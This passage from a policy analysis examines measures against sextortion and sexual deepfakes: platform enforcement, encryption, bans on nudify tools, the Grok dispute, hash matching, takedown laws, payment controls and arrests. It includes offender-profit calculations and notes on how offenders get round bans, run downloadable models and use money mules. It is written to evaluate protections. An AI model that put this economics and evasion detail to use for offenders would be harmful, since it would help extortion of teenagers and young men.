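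Both platforms are less able to protect victims when extortion starts on one and moves to the other. The company that hosts the first contact may see only a friendly conversation, while the one that carries the threat may be unable to read it. Companies can partly make up for this by warning one another about suspicious accounts. Google, for example, began sharing more information in 2025 through Lantern, an industry programme for exchanging such warnings.

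Better enforcement on public platforms could explain the faster move to private and encrypted apps that NCMEC reported in June 2026, but offenders were already switching apps in Thorn's data from 2020 to 2023. Offenders may also prefer apps where the victim is used to sharing pictures.

If enforcement on one platform pushes offenders to another, the total number of victims may still fall, because some teenagers will refuse to switch apps and some offenders will find the new platform less profitable. But a company that measures extortion only on its own service would count every offender who left as a success, even if he went on to extort as many people elsewhere.

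### Encryption and the objections to scanning

Meta made end-to-end encryption the default on Messenger in December 2023. Nevada asked a court to stop this for users under 18 in the state, and the Eighth Judicial District Court granted part of the request in July 2026 (*Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order*, 2026). Meta's witnesses had testified that many messaging services use encryption by default, including iMessage, which an estimated 80 to 85% of young Americans use. If so, companies still could not read most young people's messages if only Messenger removed encryption, and offenders could easily switch to another encrypted service.

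In March 2026 Meta reversed course on another service, Instagram, announcing that it would remove end-to-end encryption from private messages that May. eSafety urged Meta to use the change to look for extortion there before anyone reports it.

The main objection to scanning is that it exposes everyone's private conversations to find a very small number of crimes. Each false alarm may let a stranger read an intimate exchange between people who have done nothing wrong. A government could also demand that the same system search for political speech. Encryption protects teenagers too, including those hiding from a violent partner or discussing their sexuality in a hostile home.

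These objections apply much less to hidden follower lists, limits on contact and better reporting buttons, because none of them requires a company to read messages. Software on the phone can also check images without sending them to the company, as Apple's blurring feature does on an encrypted service. But some privacy advocates distrust any scanning on a person's device, because an update could make it report what it finds. A tool that only warns the user is easier to defend than one that alerts the company or the police, but it does less to stop an offender from moving on to someone else.

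### A test that would count victims

A company could test a measure such as hidden follower lists by introducing it in different regions on different, randomly chosen dates. Independent researchers would survey teenagers in every region before and after the change. They would ask about extortion on any platform in the previous year, so that the results would include victims of offenders who had moved to another platform. They would also ask whether the image was real or fake.

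It would be better to assign hidden lists to whole regions than to individual teenagers. If half of the boys in a school had hidden lists, offenders might turn to the other half, and hiding lists would seem to reduce victimization even if the total number of victims stayed the same. Offenders could also turn to other regions, so the researchers would need to track the overall number of victims over time.

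The surveys would have to be large. In the Australian study, about 3% of respondents had experienced extortion in the previous year. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 3% to 2%, researchers would need about 3,800 teenagers in each group, and more if they assigned whole regions rather than individuals. The Australian survey and Thorn's each had fewer than 2,000 respondents.

A recent change in Australia could serve as a weaker test. Since 10 December 2025, the country has required platforms including Instagram, Facebook and Snapchat to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. In the Australian survey, 57.7% of victims had experienced extortion before they turned 16, so a repeat survey in a few years could reveal a large effect. But the rule doesn't cover WhatsApp, iMessage or Discord, and there would be no similar group of Australians without the rule to compare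 against.

New Mexico can be compared with neighbouring states, where teenagers use the same platforms without the changes the court ordered. The order lasts five years and requires Meta to publish compliance reports twice a year. Those reports will show whether Meta has made the changes, but only surveys in New Mexico and its neighbours could show whether fewer teenagers become victims. Meta said after the jury's verdict in March that it would appeal, according to MLex, so the changes may come late or not at all.

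Meta already surveys its users about harm. Reuters' *Meta survey found 19% of young teen Instagram users saw unwanted nude* (2026) reports that in one survey, nearly one in five users aged 13 to 15 said they had seen unwanted nudity on Instagram. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said in a deposition that the company does not generally share survey results and that self-reported surveys are "notoriously problematic". *Meta restricted internal study showing harms to young users, US jury hears* (Dinzeo, 2026) reports that a former Meta engineering director told a Tennessee jury in July 2026 that the company had restricted access to a large study of young users' harmful experiences.

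Mosseri is right that surveys have problems. Thorn's own surveys show that the wording and position of a question can change the answers considerably. But when researchers ask the same question in the same way in regions with and without a new protection, most of those errors affect both groups equally, so the difference between the groups can be informative even if neither percentage is exactly right.

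## Whether limits on image generators and takedown rules reduce victimization

Governments have tried to limit the harm from sexual deepfakes in two ways. One is to make fakes harder to produce, by banning nudify tools or pressuring the companies that support them. The other is to make a release less damaging, by requiring platforms to remove intimate images quickly. A ban could stop offenders before they threaten anyone, while a removal rule mostly helps after someone has posted the image.

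### The companies behind a nudify site

A nudify site needs an image model, customers, a way to collect money and a company to keep it online, and somebody can intervene at each of these points. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue and Indicator (2025), a publication that investigates online deception, have traced who supplies these services.

| Part of the supply chain | Possible restriction | What researchers found |
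|---|---|---|
| Image model | Make it refuse to undress real people | Many sites have no working safeguards |
| App store | Remove nudify apps | Apps that were easy to find in March 2026 had gone from search results by June |
| Advertising | Reject the adverts | More than 25,000 ran on Meta's services in 2025 |
| Search engine | Remove the sites from results | Search brought 25% of visits to the ten largest sites |
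| Payment company | Refuse the sellers' business | Sellers often route payments through cryptocurrency firms |
| Hosting and sign-in | Withdraw the service | Six of ten leading sites let users sign in with a Google account |

The clearest success has been in the app stores. When Institute for Strategic Dialogue researchers repeated their searches three months later, they no longer found the apps, so Apple and Google had evidently acted. But the websites were still up, and 52.4% of visits to the ten largest came from people who went straight to the address. Display adverts brought only 2.7% of visits, though some regular visitors may have first heard of a site through an advert.

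Adverts have also been hard to stop. In June 2025 Meta sued a Hong Kong company that had advertised nudify apps on its services. Indicator still found at least 9,156 adverts for 11 tools on Facebook and Instagram between 10 September and the end of its count later that year. Graphika's *Don't Look at This Photograph* identifies four networks of Facebook pages that ran such adverts between August 2025 and March 2026. The networks typically advertised several web addresses at once, so blocking one leaves the others working.

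### Bans in the UK, the EU and Minnesota

By December 2026 the UK, the EU and the US state of Minnesota had all passed bans on nudify tools.

| Place | Rule on nudify tools | Status in early December 2026 | Deadline for removing images |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | A crime to supply them | Law since April, start date of the offence unclear | 48 hours |
| EU | Banned unless they have adequate safeguards | In force since 2 December | None fixed |
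| Minnesota | Companies may not let users create the images | On hold since 2 October | 48 hours, under US federal law |

The UK ban is part of the Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). The law firm Kingsley Napley gives the Act's start date as 29 June in *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026). But the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* marks some provisions as not yet in force, so the offence may have taken effect later.

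Before the Act passed, people in the UK could reach 163 of the 181 sites that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue studied. Children made 420 reports of suspected fakes to Report Remove in the first half of 2026, almost all of them before 29 June. These reports provide a baseline, and any effect of the ban on children should first appear in the figures for the following months.

The EU ban covers tools whose purpose is to make intimate images of people without their consent. It also covers general tools where such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Providers must take reasonable steps to prevent such images and correct any misuse they learn of, according to another firm, Cooley. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of global turnover.

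As the EU's ban on AI nudifiers took effect, Mantzarlis and Shultz (2026) checked the ten most popular nudifier sites. They report in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that most were still accessible from at least two EU countries, and Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026) puts the number at nine. The researchers uploaded an AI-generated picture of a woman to all ten sites. Eight removed clothing, and six undressed her completely without payment. The only safeguard was a box where users confirmed they had consent.

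The first day of the EU's ban on AI nudification is too early to judge its effect, because regulators have barely begun to enforce it. NewsIreland.EU reports in *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) that the European Commission had sent Apple, Google and Meta formal requests for information about nudify tools, and that one site under Estonian law had apparently closed.

Even good enforcement could miss most extortionists. The leading sites drew more than 38 million visits in October, of which a little over six million came from the EU, so a site could block European users and keep about five-sixths of its traffic. An offender outside Europe could still upload a photo of a Dutch teenager. Extortionists and victims often live in different countries. In Thorn's CyberTipline study, 47% of the reports had links to Nigeria or Côte d'Ivoire. To protect people in Europe from these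 offenders, regulators would have to get the sites closed everywhere or make them stop generating nude images of anyone.

### The dispute over Grok

People also make fakes with chatbots, not just nudify sites. In January 2026, people's use of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to sexualise photos caused an international outcry. One study, cited in the Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026), estimated that Grok had generated about three million sexualised images in 11 days.

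In response, British technology secretary Liz Kendall told parliament that a dormant law against creating or requesting such images would take effect that week, according to PYMNTS. She also promised an offence covering nudify tools, which later became part of the Crime and Policing Act.

The estimate of three million images is a poor guide to extortion because it does not cover what people did with them. IWF analysts found one offender on a dark web forum who shared 16 images and said Grok had made them. Three were illegal under UK law, though the analysts could not confirm where they came from. Other forum users mostly avoided Grok because they thought a mainstream service was likely to get them identified and arrested. Extortionists have the same reason to avoid it, so restrictions on Grok may do more to stop people who don't think of themselves as criminals, such as a teenager who wants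 to humiliate a classmate.

Minnesota's law prohibits companies from letting users create realistic images that show an identifiable person's intimate parts when the original photo does not. Legislators passed it 197 to 1 (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). xAI sued days before the law took effect on 1 August. A district judge refused to suspend the law, but a federal appeals court suspended it on 2 October while the case continues (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026).

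The law changed Grok during those two months. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that xAI said it had disabled nudification for users in the state and was moderating over 10% more image-editing prompts from Minnesota. This shows that a large company will respond to fines of up to $500,000 per violation, but not that fewer Minnesotans became victims, because users in other states could still upload photos of them.

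xAI argues that the law violates the constitutional right to free speech. Its complaint, as Fortune (2026) describes it, objects that the law covers images made with the person's consent and gives no protection to companies that try in good faith to prevent abuse. The company also considers the definition of an "intimate part" too broad. Masnick (2026), who writes about technology law and thinks people should shun nudify apps, agrees that the law is badly drafted and far too broad.

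In its reply to the court, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) argued that xAI had effectively conceded that the law has many constitutional uses. To overturn the whole law before the state has enforced it, xAI would have to show that the unconstitutional uses outweigh the constitutional ones. Neither court decision settled whether they do. The district judge refused xAI's request mainly because the company had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm.

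The EU rule avoids two of xAI's objections because it exempts images made with consent and systems with adequate safeguards. But a site cannot tell from a photo whether the person in it consented, and an extortionist can easily claim consent by ticking a box.

### Where users went after lawsuits and closures

In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudify sites. By February 2026 he had sued the operators of 22, according to *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026). Lakatos and Mantzarlis found that some nudify sites had shut down under pressure from lawsuits, regulators and platforms, but that the industry had adapted.

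Traffic figures suggest that many customers switch between sites. Ten leading sites together received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. One of them had about 2 million visits, over twice its monthly average for the previous winter and spring. If its traffic six months earlier was close to that average, it gained about a million visits while the group gained only about 400,000, so the other nine lost about 600,000 between them.

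A year later, the ten most popular sites had more than 38 million visits in a month. This does not show that the industry nearly quadrupled, because the two lists may contain different sites, and sites that had grown quickly would be more likely to make the later list. Still, such figures would be unlikely if the industry were shrinking.

Search engines can keep listing a website's pages after authorities seize it. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, in sexual deepfakes or on pages associated with such deepfakes. Only eight had a manipulated image online at the time, but for 26 members, search engines still listed pages from sites that had gone offline, in some cases because authorities had seized them. Shultz and colleagues want search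 engines to remove every result for a seized site. This would help politicians whose names bring up such pages, but it would not stop an extortionist from threatening to send a picture privately.

### How much a restriction has to cost an extortionist

With the illustrative numbers in the earlier profit model, mass threats are profitable as long as each fake costs less than $1.25. If a fake costs ten cents, a restriction would have to raise the price more than twelvefold to make those threats unprofitable. Closing half the sites would achieve little if the other half did not raise their prices.

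Restrictions can also make offenders spend time searching for tools. Suppose bans make nudify tools so hard to find that locating one takes two hours, and an offender values an hour at $5. The search then takes $10 worth of effort. Many teenagers who want a single picture of a classmate would give up, but for an extortionist who makes 1,000 fakes, the search adds only one cent per fake. Bans are therefore likely to deter casual users much more than organised extortionists, unless regulators close tools so quickly that offenders must keep searching.

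Freely downloadable models limit how much harder bans can make it to create synthetic images, because offenders can run these models on an ordinary computer without a website, an advert or a payment company. IWF analysts warn that people also share small files that adapt a general model to make particular kinds of image. Anyone who has downloaded such a file can pass it on privately, and no company can switch it off.

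Downloadable models usually take more skill to install than a website takes to use. If installing one costs an offender $50 in labour and the images are then free, each person contacted brings in an average profit of $1.25, so the offender recovers the $50 after contacting 40 people. A beginner may not contact that many, but a group that already runs a hundred accounts would. No matter how much websites charge, such a group would not pay much more than it costs to run its own model.

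Criminal law can ban some of these models. When the UK government introduced the bill that became the Crime and Policing Act, it announced an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI generator of child abuse images. Police who find such a model on a suspect's computer would not have to prove what he made with it, but they would first have to find him, which is difficult if he lives abroad.

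### How hash matching works

A victim doesn't need to know who made a picture to make it harder to spread. Three services use hash matching for this. Take It Down, which NCMEC runs, is for people who were under 18 in the picture. StopNCII, run by the UK charity SWGfL, is for adults. Both cover real and AI-generated images, and both work in roughly the same way:

1. The victim selects the picture on their own phone or computer.
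2. Software on the device calculates the picture's hash. The picture itself stays on the device.
3. The service adds the hash to a list that it shares with participating companies.
4. Those companies calculate the hashes of pictures on their services and compare them with the list.
5. If two hashes match, the company can check the picture against its rules and remove or block it.

Report Remove differs at the second step, because IWF analysts check the picture before they create a hash. This requires more trust from the child, but it prevents anyone from adding a harmless picture to the list.

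Victims of extortion can use these services before a picture is released, which is the services' main advantage over a takedown request. However, victims need a copy of the picture to hash. Someone threatened with a fake may have a copy from the offender, but a person who has only heard the picture described cannot use the services.

Hash matching protects people better against the release of real images than of fakes. An exact hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, but a perceptual hash records the general pattern of light and dark, so a resized or slightly altered copy can still match. A newly generated fake may match neither kind of hash because it is a different picture, even if it shows the same person. An offender with real nudes has only the pictures he has obtained, while one who uses fakes can make another for ten cents.

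Collages cause a similar problem for real images. If a boy hashes only the nude he sent, the hash may not match a collage that places it beside his face and a list of his contacts. If the offender has shown him the collage, he would do better to hash that too.

Matching also works only on participating services that have access to their users' pictures. If messages are end-to-end encrypted, a company can compare hashes only through software on the user's phone. Instagram's announced removal of end-to-end encryption from private messages in May 2026 may make matching possible there, if Meta chooses to use it.

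### The Take It Down Act

The US Take It Down Act, which is separate from NCMEC's service of the same name, became law in May 2025. The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, whether the images are real or synthetic (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2026).

The Act also makes it a crime to threaten to publish such images in order to intimidate, coerce or extort someone. For a threat involving a deepfake, the maximum prison sentence is 18 months if the victim is an adult and 30 months if the victim is a child. For a real image, the maximums are two and three years. Prosecutors can therefore act before any image is published. But the Act covers a fake only if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real picture, so a crude collage might not qualify.

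Since 19 May 2026 the Act has also required platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. The duty covers most websites and apps that host user content, and each violation can cost a company $53,088, according to the law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). Platforms must also remove "known identical copies", according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). If an offender posts a new fake, the victim may have to make a new request. The UK's 48-hour rule also requires platforms to block re-uploads of the same image.

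The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty. It has set up a complaint website and sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools. Because the US has no federal ban on these tools, the FTC accused the companies of not giving victims a way to request removal. A company could fix this by adding a request form and still keep making fakes. In September 2026 the agency was asking victims to report any platform that had not acted within 48 hours (FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026)).

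Critics worry that people will use the Take It Down Act's removal rule against lawful material, such as news photographs or pornography that adults made willingly. A platform has two days to decide and faces a large fine if it wrongly keeps an image. The Act protects it from being sued if it removes a lawful image in good faith, so the cautious choice is to remove whatever anyone reports. US copyright law lets the person who posted the material contest its removal, but the Act requires no such procedure.

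Supporters can reply that a valid request needs a signature, contact details and a statement of good faith, and that removing a lawful picture can be undone later, unlike classmates seeing a nude. These are good reasons for a short deadline, but they don't explain why the Act gives people no right to appeal afterwards, which would correct some mistakes without delaying the first removal. The FTC's complaint site will not show how common wrongful removals are, because it collects complaints about platforms that remove too little.

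### Where threatened images are sent

Offenders seem to release few of the images they threaten to publish. Thorn found a confirmed release in only about 6% of reports of these threats, so there would usually be no published image to take down. Many victims also pay within hours, before a 48-hour takedown deadline.

Most of the reported leaks went to friends and family. Victims said the leaks happened most often on Instagram, followed by YouTube, Facebook, Snapchat, Twitter and TikTok. A victim can report a public post, but may never see a private message sent to a cousin and cannot easily tell the platform where to find it. The cousin can report the message, but only after seeing the picture.

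A rough calculation shows that removal would help few of the people threatened. Suppose strangers threaten 1,000 people, release pictures of 60, and post a third of those pictures on public pages. If platforms removed every public copy within 48 hours, the rule would help 20 of the 1,000 people, and only after some viewers had seen the pictures.

Hash matching could help more victims by blocking a picture before anyone receives it. It might also help victims whose pictures would never have been released. A teenager who believes that a picture is about to go viral may be less likely to pay if he can do something about it straight away. Researchers could test this by offering the service to a random half of the people who contact a helpline, then comparing how many in each half pay.

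Removal rules are more useful to people threatened by someone they know than by a stranger. In Thorn's survey, offenders whom victims knew offline were four times as likely as strangers to distribute images or personal information. A former partner may post the pictures repeatedly, so a platform that removes them and blocks new copies can limit continuing harm. Protecting these victims is a strong reason for a 48-hour removal rule, even if it does little to stop strangers who extort money.

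## Whether payment controls, arrests and advice reduce victimization

An extortionist with a convincing fake still has to collect the money. Wyss and colleagues think generative AI has left this stage unchanged, so a bank that stops a payment thwarts the offender whether the picture is real, fake or nonexistent. But by then the offender has already threatened and frightened the victim, so blocking the payment saves only the money. Payment controls reduce the number of victims only if offenders who earn less also threaten fewer people.

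### How extortionists ask for money

In Thorn's 2025 survey, 60 victims said the offender had demanded money. Thorn asked them which methods of payment the offender wanted.

| Method | Share of the 60 victims |
|---|---|
| Payment app | 79% |
| Gift card | 23% |
| Cryptocurrency | 20% |
| Cash in person | 10% |
| Online gaming currency | 9% |

These figures describe how offenders demanded payment, since the question was "How did they want you to pay them?", although Thorn's text presents them as ways in which victims transferred money. Only 7% of all 285 victims, or about 20 people, said they had paid. With 60 answers, the margin of error on the 79% is about ten percentage points.

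Victims could name more than one payment method, and they named about 1.4 on average. An offender who already accepts both gift cards and app payments can switch to one if a company blocks the other. Payment apps are still the obvious place to start with controls, because about four-fifths of demands involved one.

The payments are usually small. The US Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN (2025), reports that a minor may pay $10 to $50 at a time and that adults typically pay $500 to $2,500. *Laundering the proceeds of online child sexual exploitation* (2025), from Canada's financial intelligence agency, FINTRAC, gives a range of 10 to 200 Canadian dollars. A bank that looks only for unusually large transfers would miss most of these payments.

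### What a bank or payment app can see

Victims often send the money to a mule, a person who passes on criminal money, knowingly or not. A bank can therefore look for signs of extortion in the victim's account or the mule's. According to FinCEN, mules who knowingly help typically keep about 20% of what passes through their accounts.

A victim may make several small, round payments to a stranger within a short time, or suddenly buy a lot of gift cards. Some victims write a plea in the payment note, such as "please stop". FinCEN and FINTRAC tell banks to look for such notes, which are hard to explain innocently. But FinCEN says offenders increasingly tell victims to write harmless notes, so this sign will probably become less useful.

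A money mule's account receives small sums from many unrelated people, often young, and soon passes the money on. This pattern is harder to hide than a single victim's payment because moving money is the account's purpose. A teenager who sends a stranger $30 may be buying a concert ticket, but someone who receives $30 from each of 40 teenagers and empties the account the same day is much more likely to be handling criminal money. However, the pattern appears only after several victims have paid, so acting on it mainly protects later victims.

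Closing a bank account hurts offenders less if they can easily replace it. The Star's *Australian police warn int'l students not to sell bank accounts* (2025) reports that criminals were offering students who were leaving Australia up to A$500 for an account, with a possible commission of about 10%. The warning covered scams and money laundering in general. If a sextortionist paid A$500 plus a 10% commission and each victim sent A$100, he would recover the price of the account after six payments. He would lose A$50 if the bank closed the account after five payments, but would be A$4,000 ahead if it closed the account after 50. Closing accounts quickly may therefore matter more than closing many of them.

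Some mules are themselves victims. eSafety says offenders use previous victims' bank accounts to receive and move payments, and FinCEN warns that offenders may force victims into this. A bank that closes such an account without asking questions could leave a frightened teenager without money and under suspicion.

Banks also pass what they find to financial intelligence agencies. FinCEN has asked US banks to put the same key term in every report about sextortion, which makes the reports easier to find and connect. FINTRAC sent Canadian police and other agencies 57 disclosures in 2024–25 that identified 157 people of interest, according to paNOW's *Sexual extortion of children for money is on the rise* (2025). Those disclosures covered all online sexual exploitation of children, not just sextortion, and the figures do not show how many payments were stopped.

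### How many payments controls would have to stop

Under the illustrative numbers in the earlier profit model, an offender who sends fakes that cost ten cents each stops making money once controls block about 58% of payments. For an offender who lures people into sending real images, in a group where 20% do so, the threshold is about 54%. If money mules take 20% of each payment, the thresholds fall to about 47% and 43%.

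The thresholds in each pair are close because luring and faking depend on the same payments. Payment controls therefore affect both methods, whereas blurring nudes mainly hinders luring and banning nudify tools mainly hinders faking.

The calculation assumes that victims give up when a payment fails. If half of them paid with a gift card instead, controls would have to block twice as many first attempts, and in the cases without a mule's fee, even blocking every first attempt would not be enough. Payment apps, banks and gift card sellers would therefore have to act together.

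### Delays and warnings

A bank could also hold the first payment to a new recipient for a day. This would work particularly well against virtual kidnapping, because the family would probably reach the relative before the payment went through and learn that there was no kidnapping. A sextortionist could still carry out the threat the next day. The victim might have calmed down or told someone by then, but the delay could also frighten a victim whose deadline was about to pass.

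Ordinary scam warnings are a poor fit for extortion because they prompt customers to check whether they know and trust the recipient, and an extortion victim already knows that the recipient is a criminal. It would be better to warn victims that paying rarely ends the threats, and to let them contact a helpline from the same screen.

National scam losses are a poor test of either measure. Australians reported losing A$2.18 billion to scams in 2025, 7.8% more than in 2024, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting Scams Report 2025*. Losses were still 29.7% below their 2022 peak, according to *Continued action critical to combat fraud* by the ACCC, the country's consumer regulator. But these totals reflect every measure against every kind of scam, and investment scams alone made up 38% of the 2025 losses. The number of A$100 extortion payments could halve or double without visibly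 changing the total. The company behind a payment app could learn more by showing a warning to a random half of the customers whose payments look suspicious, then comparing how many in each half went ahead.

### Account closures in Australia

Australia has the most encouraging record of acting against sextortion payments. In 2022 the police and AUSTRAC, the financial intelligence agency, began Operation Huntsman, which closes Australian accounts that pass victims' money to criminals overseas. By April 2023 it had led to more than 500 closures.

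Sextortion reports to Australia's national centre for reporting child exploitation fell from an average of 300 a month in 2023 to 93 a month in the first half of 2024, according to the Australian Federal Police's *Promising results as sextortion reports drop but concern for children remains*. By then, more than 1,800 bank, financial services and digital currency accounts had been closed.

This 69% fall probably came from a change specific to Australia rather than a worldwide decline in sextortion. In the UK, the IWF confirmed about half as many extortion reports in the first half of 2024 as in all of 2023, and reports of financial sextortion to NCMEC rose by more than a third in 2024.

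It is less clear that the closures were responsible. The Australian Federal Police also credit greater awareness among parents and young people. While accounts were closing, the national centre was working with Kids Helpline, Meta and a US youth organisation on advice for 13- to 17-year-olds, according to AAP's *Surge in sextortion attempts targeting Aussie youth*. The police say offenders regularly complained to one another online that it was hard to get money from young Australians. The difficulty could have arisen because banks closed the accounts or because teenagers refused to pay. Some victims may also have stopped reporting, or reported elsewhere.

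Later figures for other groups are less encouraging. Sexual extortion complaints to eSafety were still rising in the second half of 2025, and men aged 18 to 24 were the most affected. South Australia Police's *Young males increasingly targeted in online image abuse* (2026) reports a "renewed rise" in image abuse, from 268 cases in 2024–25 to 297 in 2025–26. Male victims rose from 170 to 220, while the remaining cases fell from 98 to 77. Meanwhile, Operation Huntsman had passed 3,000 closures, according to AUSTRAC.

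These figures are consistent with the earlier fall, because they cover adults and, in South Australia, other kinds of image abuse. Offenders may have turned from children to young men, who have more money. If so, the closures and advice protected children partly by shifting harm to others. To find out, researchers would need to compare monthly counts of Australian sextortion victims of all ages with the dates when accounts were closed.

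### Arrests across borders

Arresting an offender protects the people he would have threatened next. It may also deter others if they think that police could catch them too. The US agency Homeland Security Investigations gave FinCEN the following figures for October 2021 to July 2025:

| Stage | Number | Per 1,000 tips |
|---|---|---|
| Tips about sextortion | 8,483 | 1,000 |
| Victims identified | 854 | 101 |
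| Arrests | 232 | 27 |
| Indictments | 96 | 11 |
| Convictions | 16 | 2 |

Several tips may concern one offender, and some people arrested late in the period had probably not yet gone to trial, so the risk to an individual offender is higher than two in 1,000. Still, the agency made only about five arrests a month.

In September 2024 a US court sentenced the brothers Samuel and Samson Ogoshi, of Lagos, Nigeria, to 17 and a half years in prison each. They had posed as young women and extorted more than 100 people, at least 11 of them minors. A 17-year-old victim died in March 2022 as a result of the scheme. The length of the sentences may deter other offenders in Lagos who hear about them, but the two and a half years between the death and the sentencing may weaken that effect.

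The brothers had each extorted more than 50 people. If each of the 232 arrests had prevented another 50 people from becoming victims, the arrests would have spared about 11,600 people over nearly four years. That would be a large benefit, but NCMEC received more than three times that many reports of financial sextortion in 2024 alone. The assumption is also generous, because new offenders may replace those police arrest. FinCEN says most offenders work alone or in small groups, so there is often no leader whose arrest would stop many others.

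Police can sometimes reach more people by following the money. In Delaware, US prosecutors allege that six people, most of them living in the state, took part in a scheme that targeted thousands of potential victims in the United States, Canada and the UK. The group allegedly demanded about $6.9 million and received about $1.9 million through payment apps alone. One of the accused lived in Côte d'Ivoire, but US police could easily reach the alleged money mules. In Michigan, five people charged with laundering money for a sextortion scheme based in Nigeria had all pleaded guilty by April 2025. Without mules in the victim's country, overseas offenders have fewer ways to collect payment.

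### Reports after Operation Artemis

In April 2025 the FBI announced that it had put more resources into fighting financial sextortion in Nigeria through Operation Artemis. Reports of financial sextortion to NCMEC still rose by more than a third in 2025, though they should have fallen soon after the announcement if the operation had greatly reduced the number of offenders. The FBI's own count of sextortion also rose, from nearly 55,000 in 2024 to more than 75,000 in 2025, although the two totals may not cover exactly the same offences.

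These annual figures are a crude test because they combine the months before and after the announcement and include offenders in every country. The increase could have been larger without the operation, and growth elsewhere could have hidden a drop in threats from Nigeria. Monthly reports sorted by the offender's likely country would be a better test.

Offenders elsewhere may well replace those police arrest in Nigeria. FinCEN ranks places by how often banks name them as the location of people suspected of handling sextortion money. Côte d'Ivoire ranks first, followed by the United States and the Philippines, and Nigeria ranks ninth. Money for Nigerian offenders may pass through American money mules, which would lower Nigeria's rank. Even so, offenders and their helpers are spread over several continents, so an operation in one country does not reach most of them.

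### Lost and new traces

Wyss and her co-authors argue that generative AI makes offenders harder to identify. In forensic science, a trace is anything a person's presence or activity leaves behind, such as a fingerprint or a login record. Investigators can use traces to narrow a list of suspects, test whether a particular suspect committed the offence, or link several offences to one person.

Ordinary sextortion leaves many traces because the offender has to talk to the victim. Over a long conversation he may reveal where he lives or reuse a name. He often moves the victim from one platform to another, and each platform may hold different registration details that the police can compare. An offender who opens with a threat and a fake picture sends fewer messages on fewer platforms, so the police have less evidence to help them find him.

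Making the fake leaves new traces. The generating service may have a record of the uploaded photo, the request, the user's internet address and the payment. The offender's phone or computer may hold the original photo and the finished fake. These could be strong evidence in court, but Wyss and colleagues point out that the police usually need a suspect before they can obtain them. Payment records may also be less revealing than expected, because people who buy illegal AI-generated material often pay with cryptocurrency or prepaid cards, according to FinCEN.

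If the police could tell which service made a picture, they might be able to start instead by asking its operator who uploaded the victim's photo. This would require the service to mark its images and keep records, which a site built to make fake nudes has little reason to do. The approach is more promising for mainstream image generators.

The hypothetical sextortion case behind this argument has only one victim, but an offender who skips the conversation may threaten many more people. Each victim then has less evidence, but the police may be able to combine it across victims, since sextortionists often reuse their wording and may reuse accounts. Whether offenders become harder to catch overall depends on police forces and platforms sharing that evidence.

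The payment trail also remains when offenders use synthetic media. An offender who has never chatted with a victim still has to provide somewhere to send the money, such as the phone number or email address linked to a mule's account. These details make up more of the evidence when the conversation is shorter. A victim who refuses to pay can still help by saving them.

### Advice before and after a threat

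Some advice is meant to prevent extortion, and some is meant to help people who are already being threatened. The best-known preventive advice is never to send a nude. Synthetic media has made this advice less effective, but following it still protects people from offenders who need a real picture.

Other preventive advice, such as avoiding strangers online, has weaknesses that have little to do with AI. In Thorn's survey, 36% of victims knew the offender in person. Criminal groups also make themselves look less like strangers by sending follow requests to whole schools, sports teams and youth groups, according to eSafety's *Lifting the veil on sextortion*.

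The advice for people who already face a threat works equally well for real and fake images. Australian and US agencies agree on most of it. They tell victims not to pay, to save the evidence, to report and block the account, and to tell someone they trust. The order matters because a victim who deletes everything in a panic may destroy evidence the police need. In Thorn's survey, 22% of victims deleted the app and 18% closed their account, but Thorn didn't ask whether they had saved the messages first.

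NCMEC gives slightly different advice, telling children to get help before deciding whether to pay. This may be easier to follow than a flat instruction not to pay, because a terrified teenager doesn't have to be sure that the threat is empty. A child who has already paid is also less likely to feel that he has broken a rule and that it is too late to ask for help.

Campaigns that tell victims to seek help should also name a free service. FinCEN warns of swindlers who pose as lawyers, police or recovery experts and charge high fees to retrieve the pictures, so a victim who searches for help in a panic may lose money a second time.

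This advice mostly reduces the harm to each victim, since it comes after the threat. It could also reduce the number of future victims if enough people refuse to pay. In the profit model, 20% of the people who reply pay, and mass threats with fakes become unprofitable if that share falls below 8.5%. Advice that persuaded 35% of those who would have paid to refuse would not be enough alone, nor would payment controls that stopped 35% of attempted payments, but together they would bring the share just below 8.5%.

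### Campaigns and school programmes

In June 2026 eSafety launched "If sextortionists were honest", a campaign aimed at young men. Men and boys made 86% of the sexual extortion reports that eSafety received in 2025, and men aged 18 to 24 made 42%. The campaign's videos show what extortionists would say if they admitted what they were doing. eSafety and its partner agencies based the scripts on real reports and used generative AI for some of the pictures and videos, because some offenders use it too.

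The campaign's stated aim is to expose the tactics and help people recognise the warning signs. Achieving this would make more people aware of sextortion, but might not reduce the number of victims. Someone who can spot a false profile is less likely to send a picture, but can still be threatened with a fake one. In that case, advice on what to do next will help more than knowing the warning signs.

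eSafety could assess whether the campaign works by tracking how many complainants had already paid and how long they had waited before asking for help. If the campaign is working, more of them should ask for help early and before paying. That would be evidence of less harm per victim, though not of fewer victims. The number of complaints is harder to interpret, because a higher number in late 2026 than a year earlier could mean that extortion had grown or that the campaign had persuaded more victims to come forward.

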